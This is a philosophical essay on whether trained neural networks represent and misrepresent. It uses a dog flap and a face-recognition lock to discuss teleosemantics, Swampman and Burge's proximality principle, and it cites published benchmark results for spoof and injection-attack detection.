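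Some philosophers reply that malfunction is just statistically unusual behaviour. On a street where D occurs for 990 dogs and 10 foxes, the foxes are the exceptions. But if someone moves the flap to the edge of a wood, where D occurs for 400 dogs and 600 foxes, the dogs become the exceptions, although the network hasn't changed. On this view, a defect that affected most flaps would also no longer count as a defect. Other functionalists, including David Lewis in 1980, spoke of the role a state normally plays in a population, partly to allow for pathology. This works better for the copy, which belongs with the other flaps of its make, but it is unclear which population the chance network belongs to.

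Under the causal abstraction approach described earlier, a network misrepresents when it departs from an algorithm that it nearly implements, whatever its history. If all three networks nearly implement *unlatch for dogs*, all three are wrong about the fox. However, *unlatch for dogs and for foxes at dusk* matches their behaviour more closely, so we need a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm. Simplicity may be a good reason for understanding the network, but it is less clear that a preference for simple explanations can make it a fact that the network was wrong.

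### Swampman

Donald Davidson published the best-known case against historical theories in 1987, as a possible objection to his own. In it, lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing odd. But Swampman did not evolve, learn anything or have a designer, so on standard teleosemantics his parts have no functions and his brain states have no content. He would therefore have no beliefs about those friends. Likewise, D in the chance network would not be about dogs, so that network would be neither right about a dog nor wrong about the fox.

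Many people find this hard to accept for Swampman, though perhaps less so for a file of random numbers. Karen Neander argued that they resist it out of habit. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye exists without a process such as natural selection behind it, so we are used to inferring a function from the appearance of design, and we do so even for Swampman, where the inference fails.

Ruth Millikan and Neander also compared content to water. In 1700 it was natural to think that some water might not be H₂O, but if water is H₂O, this was never possible. Similarly, if having content consists in having a certain kind of history, a Swampman with beliefs only seems possible. This is a fair reply if we already have good reason to think that content is historical, but it does not provide that reason.

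David Papineau concedes more, allowing that Swampman might have beliefs, but he says that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics reply that some actual cases resemble Swampman. Papineau can set aside the chance network because nobody will ever encounter it, but people regularly use trained networks for jobs that played no part in their training, and those networks also lack the relevant history.

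Other philosophers still appeal to functions but define them without reference to history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. On Nanay's account, Swampman could have functions from his first moment, but a dog flap has no fitness to improve. We could extend either account to the flap only by substituting its owner's interests for the organism's, and the chance network would then have functions as soon as someone found it useful.

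*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, gives Swampman content on different grounds. On its account, his thoughts would still be well explained as optimised to match the world, whether or not any optimisation took place, much as a chess grandmaster's moves are well explained by a desire to win. This treats the chance network and the trained one alike. But the problem with dispositions returns, because we have to decide whether D is better explained as optimised for dogs or for dogs and the occasional fox, without being able to point to what any process optimised it for.

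### Whether training is selection

The historical view separates the trained network from the chance network only if training is the kind of history that creates functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection, in which weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist, just as traits that improve fitness are in nature. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas training moves weights toward lower error, but they consider this difference irrelevant because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

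A more troublesome difference is that natural selection acts on a population, in which some variants leave more copies than others, while training usually adjusts a single network. Suppose that a weight is 0.50, that the error would rise by 0.2 per unit increase in the weight, and that the step size is 0.1. The training program moves the weight to 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. The two versions of the network never existed at the same time, so neither outcompeted the other.

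Justin Garson has argued for a looser notion of selection that requires only what he calls differential retention, in which some items persist and others do not because of what they do. On this view, the brain can select among its connections even though connections do not reproduce. Pruning, in which engineers delete the connections that contribute least to a network, fits this description closely. Ordinary training fits it less well, because the program calculates a better nearby value for each weight instead of trying several and keeping one. Still, once a weight reaches a value where any small change would raise the error, it stays there for that reason, which looks a lot like retention.

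It would be odd for much to depend on this. Another company could arrive at the same weights by evolutionary search, producing thousands of randomly altered networks, keeping the best and repeating the process. That is selection by any standard, and it is hard to believe that D would mean *dog* in that company's network and nothing in the trained one. Teleosemantic theorists have also long accepted functions that come from individual learning. In evolution, learning and training, an item's past effects help explain why it is there now, which is true of D in the trained network but not in the chance network.

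### What training rewards

Even if training gives D a function, that function may not be to detect dogs, because the training program compared the network's outputs with labels, not with animals.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to word embeddings, a related case in which lists of numbers stand for words. An abstract from Umeå University for a talk by Mallory identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which learns embeddings based on which words occur near one another in text. Mallory argues that an embedding describes the contexts in which its word appears, so the embedding for "dog" would describe those contexts and not the animal. Mallory also classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. Embeddings also meet Millikan's requirement of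 a systematic mapping.

By similar reasoning, D might represent *an image that people label "dog"*. The difference matters whenever the labels are wrong. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) give the example of SmartCredit, an imaginary network that assigns credit scores. Its programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. It gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a very poor score of 550. If the assessors had always underrated people like Lucie, her 550 may be exactly the score it was trained to give. One could call it an accurate forecast of what an assessor would say or an inaccurate measure of her creditworthiness.

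Cappelen and Dever argue that content in AI systems depends on factors outside them. For the predicate "high risk", they start from SmartCredit's causal history and adapt Saul Kripke's account of reference, on which a name keeps referring to the same thing as speakers pass it on. On this kind of account, the network's scores could be about creditworthiness because the assessors' scores were. For predication, the act of applying a predicate to something, they turn to teleofunctional role. They note that a different training set could have turned the same program into one for judging political affiliation, but this example does not isolate the effect of history, because the weights would also have been different.

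Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a system trained to predict words may come to represent the world because doing so is an efficient means of prediction. Similarly, tracking dogs is a good way to match labels, as long as the people writing the labels can recognise dogs. This makes it plausible that some of the network's states track dogs, which lends support to the view that D represents dogs, but D could still represent labels instead.

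A more realistic pair of identical networks shows that selection does little to settle what each one represents. Suppose two engineers each train a network on the same images in the same order, starting from the same random weights. Both label the same images 1 and the rest 0. One engineer means 1 to stand for dogs and the other means it to stand for pets, but every pet in the images is a dog. If their computers carry out exactly the same steps, the networks end up identical. When shown a cat, neither network enters D. This seems right for the network meant for dogs, but the one meant for pets seems to have missed a pet.

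The two networks have the same selection history, so only the engineers' intentions distinguish them. Philosophers disagree about how far intentions determine the functions of artefacts, a debate the Umeå abstract also discusses. A purely physical theory of content still cannot rely on intentions. But someone could accept that a network gets its content from its makers, as a road sign does, and apply the purely physical theory only to the makers.

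### Shea's account of robust and stable outcomes

Nicholas Shea's theory, set out in a 2018 book, allows functions to come from several sources, so it matters less whether training resembles evolution. The theory concerns outcomes (movements, actions and their consequences) and sets three conditions on the system that produces them.

The outcome must be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes just passes. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning or by having helped the system to survive, although Shea also accepts functions that come from design. The system must produce the outcome through internal components that stand in exploitable relations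 to the environment. A component may carry information about something by correlating with it, or the relations among several components may match relations among things in the world, as on a map.

Letting dogs in meets the first condition, because the flap opens for dogs of many breeds, at different angles and in different light. D also correlates with dogs, which gives the flap an exploitable relation. Both points are equally true of the chance network. It fails only on stabilisation, since on its first day nothing has made letting dogs in a stable outcome. The disagreement over history is therefore about this one condition, which the network could later meet. Landau and Keren report that Shea treats Swampman in the same way, as having no settled content at first but acquiring it as he interacts with his environment and learns from feedback.

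Shea also does not require a strict division between producers and consumers. This suits deep networks, in which every middle layer uses the output of one layer and supplies the input to another. Critics have replied that his conditions count too many systems as representational, or that the distinction they draw is not important for explanation. Because his way of assigning content resembles Millikan's and Papineau's, it may also face the problem of the infected fly.

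### Whether downstream use presupposes content

Wu (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Wu argues that teleosemantics, among other theories, assumes what it should explain when it tries to say how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation. But teleosemantics gives a state content only if selection has embedded it in the right kind of downstream use, and Wu thinks a system that uses its states as guides already seems to represent. Wu objects similarly to Shea's theory, which requires a suitable architecture.

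A teleosemantic theorist can answer by describing how D is used without mentioning content. In the flap, a layer multiplies D's numbers by weights, adds them up and sends a current to a motor. Training kept this arrangement because of its effects on the error. This description doesn't presuppose that D is about anything, so the theorist can use it to explain how D came to be about dogs.

Wu would probably say that such use is too thin, because the representations Wu wants to explain require downstream operations that are sensitive to what a state is about, and not merely to its position in a statistical space. But it is hard to see what could meet that requirement, taken literally. The motor responds to dogs only by way of numbers, and a toad's muscles respond to food only by way of nerve impulses. If sensitivity to content means more than responding to a pattern that selection or learning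 has tied to something in the world, Wu needs to explain what else it involves.

Wu also requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, and not just in an observer's judgement. This requirement is harder for ordinary networks to meet. During training, a program calculates the error and corrects the weights. The company then sells the network without that program, and nothing in the flap detects that the fox was not a dog. One could count the training program as part of the system while it runs, or hold that a function acquired in training sets the standard even after the program has gone. The toad may also fail Wu's requirement, because nothing in it need detect that a pellet was not food, yet most philosophers in this debate want to allow that the toad can be wrong.

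### Copies, fine-tuned networks and new uses

The copy is the easiest case for historical theories. A newly hatched toad's heart has a function because it descends from hearts that natural selection favoured, even though selection never acted on that heart itself. Similarly, no training program adjusted the weights in that particular flap, but they descend from the trained network's weights. Millikan also allows a new item to derive its function from the mechanism that made it, and a file-copying program's function is to reproduce what is in the original. It would be awkward if copies lost their content, because the networks in phones and door locks are normally copies of networks trained on other computers.

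Engineers fine-tune a trained network by training it further on a new task. Suppose they fine-tune the dog network to keep foxes out of a henhouse, and D, now slightly altered, ends up driving the output "fox". Similarly, a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' forelimbs did. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore tie functions to recent selection, and on that approach D comes to represent foxes. This change need not happen at an exact training step.

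Engineers often freeze a network's early layers during fine-tuning, which fixes their weights. A frozen edge detector stays the same whether or not it helps, so fine-tuning does not select it. If the layer is left unfrozen and its weights stay the same because changing them would raise the error, fine-tuning helps explain why they are there. The weights could be identical in both cases. Under a theory based on recent selection, the edge detector would have a new function in the unfrozen network and only its old function in the frozen one, unless the theory also allows an item to keep its function while it remains useful, as some versions do.

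A network can also get a new use without any change to its weights. Suppose a farmer downloads the dog network and connects it to an alarm that should sound when a wolf approaches the sheep. Wolves look enough like dogs to produce D. If D's function comes only from training, D still represents dogs, and the network misrepresents every wolf even though the alarm works as the farmer intended. If design counts, as Shea allows, the farmer's decision may already have given D a new function.

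The farmer might instead try five downloaded networks for a month each and keep the one that misses the fewest wolves. This is differential retention of whole networks, so the chosen network would arguably have a function that its training never gave it. The chance network could acquire a function in the same way. On this reading, its lack of content is temporary, and how a network originated matters less than why people kept it.

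The network in the dog flap has also been put to a new use, though less obviously. Image classifiers usually learn from photographs, so it may never have encountered a live dog before the company installed it. In training, D occurring in response to a photograph of a dog always counted as a success. Training alone therefore gives little reason to call it an error if D occurs when somebody holds such a photograph up to the camera.

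### If experience depends on content

History also matters to philosophers who think that content determines what an experience is like. Fred Dretske, in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), held that the quality of a sensory experience consists in the properties the senses have the function of indicating. Michael Tye defended a related view in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), but added that the content must be poised to influence beliefs and desires, so whether a state is an experience depends partly on its downstream role. If content depends on history and experience depends on content, then two physical duplicates could differ in what their experiences are like, or only one of them could have experiences.

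This makes Swampman a more serious problem. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment, in which case Swampman has experiences if Davidson did. If Swampman has a sensation of red, something presumably seems red to him, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske gave up the assumption that physical duplicates must have the same experiences. Neander and Papineau have instead separated consciousness from representation, so that a creature could be conscious without having states that represent anything.

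Block's 1990 paper "Inverted Earth" argues that the content of an experience can change while the experience stays the same, so content cannot be what fixes experience. He imagined a planet like ours except that everything has the complementary colour and the colour words are swapped to match. The sky there is yellow, and people call it "blue". While you sleep, scientists fit your eyes with lenses that invert colours and take you to this planet. When you wake, the sky looks the same as always because the lenses cancel out the difference. At first you are mistaken, because your visual state represents blue and the sky is yellow. But after you have lived there for many years, Block argued, the state comes to represent yellow, as it does for the locals, even though your experience has not changed.

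Someone who holds that evolution determines the content of sensory states can deny that the content changes on Inverted Earth. Your visual system evolved to indicate blue by entering this state, and a few decades there do not alter that. But this view implies that you remain wrong about the colour of everything you see for the rest of your life, however well you get on. A theory on which recent use can create new functions avoids that result, but it has to accept that the content shifts. Allowing recent use to create functions would let Swampman or the chance network acquire content over time, but it also makes a theory of experience vulnerable to Inverted Earth.

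Writers on AI have drawn cautious conclusions from these views. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss David Rosenthal's proposal that colour experiences accompany representations arranged by similarity, with red closer to orange than to yellow. They cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 examples pairing shades of red with numerical colour codes, and found it could then match blues to their codes. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models may meet this structural condition, a weaker claim than that they experience colour. If GPT-3 does meet the condition, a chance duplicate of it would too.

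An artificial system would have to meet a further condition under Dretske's theory, which reserves experience for representations with natural functions, such as those of the senses. He distinguished these from the functions that instruments have because people assign them. Whether a trained network could qualify would depend partly on whether its functions come from the training process itself or from the purposes of the people who ran it.

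## A face-recognition lock shown a face, a photograph and an injected video

The dog flap's network was trained on photographs, so its training gives little reason to call it wrong when it classifies a photograph of a dog as a dog. Face-recognition networks are also trained on photographs, but the owner of a face-recognition lock cares a great deal whether it is shown her face or a picture of it.

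### Where the three chains meet

The encoder produces the state (0.88, 0.12) for the owner's face in the morning and (0.80, 0.25) for the photograph at noon. Both are close enough to the stored record, so the consumer outputs "match" for both. From that point on, nothing in the lock differs between morning and noon.

The evening's video is an exact copy, so its chain joins the morning's much earlier, at the pixels. But an injected video could instead be a computer-generated video of the owner. It would contain pixels that no camera produced, and its chain, like the photograph's, might join the morning's only at the match.

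The point where the causal chains meet limits how an engineer can make the lock reject the fakes. She can block the photograph by adding a component that detects how its pixels differ from those of a real face. An injected video that exactly copies the camera's data for a real face has no such difference, so she has to use other information, such as how the data reached the encoder.

### Telling a photograph from a face

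Engineers call the first kind of defence presentation attack detection, or spoof detection. A spoof detector typically gives each image a score and compares the score with a threshold. Biometric Update's *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* describes a 2026 competition whose organisers counted scores of 50 or more as genuine. Suppose we add such a detector to the lock and require both a match and a score of at least 50 to open it. If the detector gives the owner's face 90 and the photograph 20, the photograph fails. The copy injected in the evening still gets 90, because the detector receives the same pixels as it did in the morning.

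Two error rates describe a spoof detector's performance: the share of attacks it accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) measured both rates for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. The test used images of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. The algorithms received only stored images, so they could not use blink prompts or infrared lighting.

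Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. For one type of attack, which NIST did not describe publicly, the best algorithm accepted 13 per cent of attacks with the threshold set to reject 1 per cent of genuine images. With the threshold set to accept 1 per cent of attacks, the best algorithm rejected 20 per cent of genuine images.

Printed photographs and images on screens were much easier to detect. Four algorithms accepted essentially none of them while rejecting 1 per cent of genuine images. Errors rose for every algorithm when the view was too close to show the edges of the photograph or tablet and the hands holding it, although the best still accepted only 0.5 per cent. This suggests that many of the algorithms relied partly on edges and hands, not only on differences between paper and skin. As with the toad's prey signal, the features that trigger a spoof detector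 may differ from what its users want it to detect.

Later tests of commercial systems gave less encouraging results. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers a test for the US Department of Homeland Security of 12 passive systems, which work from the captured images alone. Only one met the department's limit on accepted attacks, letting through 1.7 per cent of them while rejecting fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. This is compatible with NIST's results for photographs, because those come from the best algorithms, and Ngan and colleagues found notable detection capabilities in only a small share of the algorithms they tested. In October, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reported on the department's benchmarks for a round called RIVR-2, which cover deepfake detection as well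 as spoof detection and face matching. The results for the 12 passive systems were anonymous, but the department plans to publish named results for RIVR-3.

Spoof detectors can also reject genuine faces. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 paid volunteers with three smartphone models and ran the images through nine commercial spoof detectors. The vendors had set their detectors to reject about 1 per cent of genuine users. In office lighting, seven of the nine kept rejections below 3 per cent on every phone, but in near darkness only one did. One detector rejected nobody in office lighting, but in near darkness it rejected 66 per cent of people photographed with one phone and 4 per cent of those photographed with another.

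All of these volunteers were genuine, so sorting the detector's states by distant cause would put a well-lit face and a badly lit one in the same class, even though the detector often treated them differently. Sorting by dispositional role follows the detector's decisions more closely, but it makes a state's kind depend on the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold from 50 to 15, the photograph's score of 20 is enough to open the door. The encoder and the detector compute exactly what they did before, but by this test the state behind the score now belongs to a different kind.

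### Tests for injected video

NIST left injected images out of its evaluation. A recognised way of testing defences against them came later, with CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European technical specification also known as CEN/TS 18099. The scope statement in the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), includes testing whether a system accepts legitimate users. It excludes attacks in front of the camera, which the ISO standard on presentation attacks covers. The two kinds of test therefore cover attacks that enter the system at different points.

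Published results so far are very good. According to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*, Innovatrics' software accepted none of the injected attacks and rejected 1.3 per cent of genuine users. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports another test in which no attack succeeded. Companies have little reason to publicise failures, so these results deserve some caution. Even if none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

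The rules for these tests are still changing. Singal's *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (2026) reports that certain regulated providers of digital identity services in the EU have until the end of 2026 to meet testing rules that cover spoofs, injection and face-matching accuracy. In the United States, the main accreditation programme for testing laboratories did not accredit tests against CEN/TS 18099 when Biometric Update published *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*. ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* is a working draft of an international standard, planned for publication in 2027 according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by a testing company. One vendor has proposed an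 industry group to deal with gaps in how people define and evaluate injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*.

A system can detect an exact copy if it uses more than the image itself. An engineer at Innovatrics explains that its software weighs signals from the device and the session together with the image. In the notation from the first section, the decision is then g(h(x), c) instead of g(h(x)), where c is whatever the lock records about how the data arrived. Two images that give the same h(x) can therefore lead to different decisions when c differs.

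Storing past images would also help. A camera almost never captures exactly the same image twice, so the lock could refuse an evening image identical to one from the morning.

The number of states therefore depends on how much of the lock we include. The three openings involved two encoder states and one match decision, but a lock that also records c could be in three different states overall. Engineers can choose whichever description suits the job, but philosophers have argued over whether one of these descriptions captures what perceiving fundamentally is.

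### Burge's proximality principle

Tyler Burge defended one answer in "Disjunctivism and Perceptual Psychology" (2005). His proximality principle holds, roughly, that the same proximal stimulation produces the same kind of perceptual state in a perceiver who starts from the same psychological state. Proximal stimulation is what physically reaches the senses, such as the pattern of light on the retina. The principle assumes that the perceiver's internal inputs are also the same and that the perceptual system works without malfunction or interference.

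Burge argued that the science of vision depends on this principle. Vision scientists try to explain how the visual system uses light on the retina to perceive objects at some distance. If two distant objects send exactly the same light to an eye in the same condition, the visual system has no other information to tell them apart, so the explanation of the state it forms must be the same in both cases.

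The principle has no direct consequence for the photograph, which normally sends different light into the lens than the face does. Different stimulation can still produce the same kind of state, and usually does when we see one object from several angles, but the principle doesn't guarantee it. In the evening, the sensor may be receiving light from an empty porch while the encoder receives the injected video. If the sensor counts as part of the perceptual system, the injection looks like a case of interference, which the principle excludes. If the pixels count as the stimulation, the principle applies, and a simple lock is in the same kind of state in the morning and the evening. The lock that remembers its earlier images can respond differently to the copy without violating the principle, because it starts from a different prior state.

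For a cleaner example, suppose the owner's identical twin stands on the porch and sends exactly the same light into the lens. On Burge's principle, the lock enters the same kind of state for both sisters. The state need not be accurate both times or concern the same person, because Burge allows two perceptual states of one kind to pick out different objects, and one of them may pick out nothing.

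Burge has another reason to hesitate to say that the lock perceives. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023) explains that Burge reserves perception for systems with perceptual constancies, which are capacities to track the same feature of the world as the stimulation changes. A tiger stalking a deer, for example, has to keep track of the deer's size as the distance changes. Burge thinks that a system without constancies only registers information, and that calling its states accurate or inaccurate explains nothing further. A good face encoder has something resembling a constancy, since it gives similar lists for one person across many angles and expressions. The low-light results show how unreliable such a capacity can be in a spoof detector. It is doubtful that the encoder's capacity is enough for perception in Burge's sense, but it makes the encoder a better candidate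 than a thermostat.

Burge also objects to teleosemantics on the grounds that interacting successfully with something is different from detecting it accurately. Spoof detectors illustrate the difference. Suppose a bank sets its detector's threshold to catch 99 per cent of attacks, at which point it also rejects 20 per cent of genuine customers. If one attempt in 1,000 is an attack, the detector will raise about 200 false alarms for every attack it catches. The bank may accept this if fraud costs enough.

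According to de Sá Pereira, Millikan replies with the example of a monkey's alarm, which protects monkeys from predators without being reliable. By the same reasoning, the bank's alarm can mean *attack* no matter how often it is false. De Sá Pereira is unconvinced and argues that accuracy and biological fitness cannot be separated in real perception, because predators that misperceived their prey would hardly ever catch it. The bank could make a similar argument about its detector's few correct alarms, but the other 200 were false, so accuracy on each occasion and overall success are still different measures.

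### Disjunctivism

Disjunctivists hold that perceiving something and hallucinating it are fundamentally different kinds of mental state, even if the person cannot tell which is happening. Many of them are naive realists. *Naïve Realism and Phenomenology* (Kim 2023) describes naive realism as the view that to perceive is to be directly aware of things in one's surroundings. A person who hallucinates a tree has no tree to be aware of, so on this view she is in a different kind of mental state from someone who sees one. Disjunctivism is named after the "or" in the description that covers both people, who are either seeing a tree or merely seeming to.

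Burge presented his principle as an argument against this view. Suppose that a certain brain activity is enough to make somebody hallucinate a tree. The same activity occurs in someone who sees a tree, so she should also have whatever experience it is enough to produce. It is then hard to say what her relation to the real tree adds to the explanation of her experience. The same argument applies to the simple lock. The list (0.88, 0.12) is enough to draw the bolt in the evening, and the same list occurs in the morning, so the owner's presence seems to add nothing to the explanation of why the bolt moved.

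Disjunctivists respond in different ways. M. G. F. Martin concedes that a hallucination with the same immediate cause as a perception has something in common with it, but he describes the common element only negatively. On Kim's account of his view, the character of such a hallucination consists solely in the person's inability to tell it apart, by introspection, from a certain genuine perception. The hallucination is therefore described by reference to the perception, and no independent common element replaces the perception in the explanation.

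One objection Kim considers is that a dog presumably cannot reflect on its experiences at all, so in one sense it cannot tell any two of them apart by reflection. If that were enough to make experiences the same, all the dog's hallucinations would be alike. Martin replies that what matters is whether reflection could in principle distinguish the experiences, not whether a particular creature can reflect. This reply is hard to apply to a lock, which has no introspection and, we may assume, no experiences. We could ask instead whether some part of the lock can distinguish two states. The matching rule cannot distinguish the morning state from the noon state after reducing both to "match", but the spoof detector can. Neither can distinguish the morning state from an exact copy. This test of sameness depends on which part of the lock we choose, and it no longer concerns the character of experience,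 which was Martin's subject.

John McDowell's disjunctivism is mainly about knowledge. He holds that when somebody sees that a tree is there, the fact itself is available to her, and this gives her a better basis for belief than an appearance that could have been false. In reply to Burge, he argued that vision science describes how the visual system works, whereas his own claim is about the standing of the person who perceives. If that is right, vision scientists could assign her visual system the same kind of state when she sees a tree and when she only seems to, without refuting him. The lock has no beliefs to justify, but the same contrast applies to someone who reads its records. The morning and evening entries are both "match", but only the morning entry was recorded because the lock detected its owner.

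Burge's principle is the better guide to why the bolt moves on a given occasion, but it is less useful for explaining what the lock would do next. If the owner walked away in the morning, the camera's images would change, and so would the state. If she walked past during the evening's video, nothing in the encoder would change. Two openings can therefore involve the same momentary state but differ in how that state depends on the owner.

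### Whether the lock detects its owner

In 1961, Grice used a similar difference to argue for a causal condition on seeing. In his example, it looks to a man as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one, but somebody has caused this appearance by stimulating his brain. The appearance is accurate, yet he does not see the clock. The lock is in the same position if the evening's video plays while the owner happens to be on the porch.

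A causal condition alone admits too many cases. The owner's face also helped cause the noon opening, because somebody once photographed it. Similarly, the sun helps cause us to see a hand in daylight, but we don't see the sun whenever we see the hand. Grice proposed identifying the right kind of causal connection by example, as the kind by which a hand in good light makes it look as if there is a hand, and leaving the details to specialists. For the lock, a specialist could describe the route from a face through the lens to the encoder. But if the definition includes this standard route, we need to know how far a system can depart from it and still detect the owner.

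David Lewis took up that problem in "Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision" (1980). A veridical hallucination is a hallucination that happens to match the scene in front of the person. Lewis argued that someone sees when the scene causes a matching experience as part of a suitable pattern of dependence, in which many different scenes would have produced correspondingly different experiences. He imagined a prosthetic eye in which a small television camera sends signals through a computer to electrodes in the brain. Lewis held that a person with this device really sees if her experiences vary with the scene in the right way.

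Whether the lock detects the owner depends on what its encoder would have done if the scene had been different. In the morning, a stranger in the owner's place would have produced a different state, and so would an empty porch. In the evening, the encoder would have been in the state (0.88, 0.12) whatever was on the porch. The lock therefore detects the owner only in the morning, although its encoder is in the same state both times.

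Whether the data are injected does not by itself determine whether the lock detects someone. If a technician replaces the lock's broken camera with one that connects to the electronics by a different route, the data enter in place of the original sensor's output, as in an injection, but the encoder's states again vary with what is on the porch. On Lewis's account, this is like the prosthetic eye, and the lock detects whoever stands there. If somebody instead feeds in a live video of the owner from her office, the encoder's states vary with her face, so the lock arguably detects her but is wrong about where she is.

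The photograph is an intermediate case. If it had shown a stranger, the bolt would have stayed shut, so the lock's state depends on the photograph. It also depends on how the owner looked when somebody took the picture, but not on how she looks at noon or whether she is nearby. Some philosophers, following Kendall Walton, think we literally see people through photographs of them. Even on that view, the lock would be detecting the owner as she was on the day of the photograph, but the door should open only if she is there now.

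Lewis's account also implies that a lock can fail to see its owner even when light from her face opens it in the usual way, a consequence many people resist. This would happen if a device watched the porch, ready to inject the owner's video if anyone else appeared. The device does nothing when the owner arrives, but the encoder would have been in a matching state whoever had come. Lewis considered a human case, in which a censor stands ready to impose one particular experience, and accepted that the person does not see. One can object that an idle device should make no difference to what the lock detects, because the light followed the ordinary route and the actual causal chain matters more than what would have happened otherwise. Both sides can still agree that the encoder's state is the same with the device as without it.

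### Whether the photograph works only because the face does

Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence seems at first to explain why accepting the photograph is a mistake. The lock is meant to open for the owner's face, and a photograph opens it by looking like that face. If her face stopped producing a match, we would expect her photograph to stop too, but we could stop the photograph from producing a match without stopping her face from doing so. On Fodor's theory, the match would then represent the owner's face and misrepresent the photograph.

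Engineers can make these changes, so we can check which inputs each one blocks. For the last change, we assume the owner shows the lock the same view of her face as in the morning.

| Change to the lock or the owner | Her face still opens it | Her old photograph still opens it | The exact copy still opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a check that rejects flat surfaces | Yes | No | Depends on whether the check uses only the pixels |
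| Cover the lens | No | No | Yes |
| Accept data only from the lock's own camera | Yes | Yes | No |
| The owner's face changes greatly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain the encoder so that the morning's pixels no longer match | No | Probably not | No |

The flat-surface check supports Fodor because it blocks the photograph without affecting recognition of the face. But the dependence fails if the owner's face changes greatly through age or injury, since the lock no longer recognises her while the old photograph still matches the old record. Fodor could reply that the relevant law is about faces with a certain look, and that the owner no longer has that look. The match would then mean *a face that looks like this*, and the lock would be correct to match her twin. That may be a reasonable content for a face encoder, but the owner wanted the lock to identify her in particular.

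The reply also has to show that the link from photographs depends on the link from faces in the required way. An engineer could reverse the spoof detector's output, so that the lock opened for a photograph of the owner and refused her face. This would break the link from the face and leave the link from the photograph intact, which is the opposite of what the ordinary detector does. Fodor might say that reversing the detector is too drastic a change to consider, but then he needs a way to measure how drastic a change is without assuming that the lock is for faces, and by most measures reversing one comparison in a program is a very small change.

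Fodor intended the asymmetric dependence to hold between causal links as they are now, not between past events. The fact that there would be no photograph of the owner if she had no face therefore does not rescue the asymmetry. The lock's own history also need not begin with her face. In the remote identity checks that Howard and colleagues describe, the system compares a new picture of someone with the photograph on an identity document. If we set up the lock from such a document, its record comes from a photograph before its camera has ever captured her face.

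An exact copy is a bigger problem for Fodor's theory. Covering the lens stops the face from producing the encoder's state but not the copy, and accepting data only from the lock's own camera stops the copy but not the face. So the face's link to the state and the copy's link to it don't depend on each other. Both depend on the link from this array of pixels to the state, which is why retraining the encoder breaks them together. For this one view of the owner, asymmetric dependence points to the pixels as the content, in which case the lock is right in the evening. But other views of her produce other arrays, and no single array underlies all the links, so the wider problem from the first section returns.

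A causal theorist could still exclude the injected video by counting only causes that operate when the lock is performing its function. But the theorist would then be relying on the function to separate the face from the copy.

### The same encoder in a photo album

Suppose a developer copies the lock's encoder into a photo album, a program that sorts pictures by who is in them. The album uses the same stored record and the same threshold of 0.30, and it adds matching pictures to a folder for the owner. The developer gives it a digital picture with exactly the same pixels that the lock received from the noon photograph. The encoder again computes (0.80, 0.25), which is 0.18 from the stored record, so the picture goes into the folder. The album has made no mistake, although the lock made one with the same pixels, state and distance.

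Papineau's formula accounts for the difference. The lock responds to a match by drawing back the bolt, and the purpose is to let the owner in. This succeeds if she is at the door, so the match represents *the owner is here now*. The album responds to a match by filing the picture, and the purpose is to build a folder of pictures of her. This succeeds if she is in the picture, so the match represents *this is a picture of the owner*. When both systems are shown a photograph of her, the lock's content is false and the album's is true.

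If consumers fix content in this way, two encoders can have the same weights, inputs and present states while those states represent different things. An engineer who examined only the encoders could not discover that one of them was misrepresenting. Copying an encoder would not copy its content, because the copy's content would depend on what the developer connected it to. The lock and the album differ in their effects, since one opens a door and the other files a picture, whereas the house lock and the museum cabinet behave identically. Dispositional role is therefore enough to distinguish the lock's state from the album's, but it does not determine that opening the door for a photograph is an error. To establish that, the consumer theorist also needs to appeal to the purpose of opening the door.

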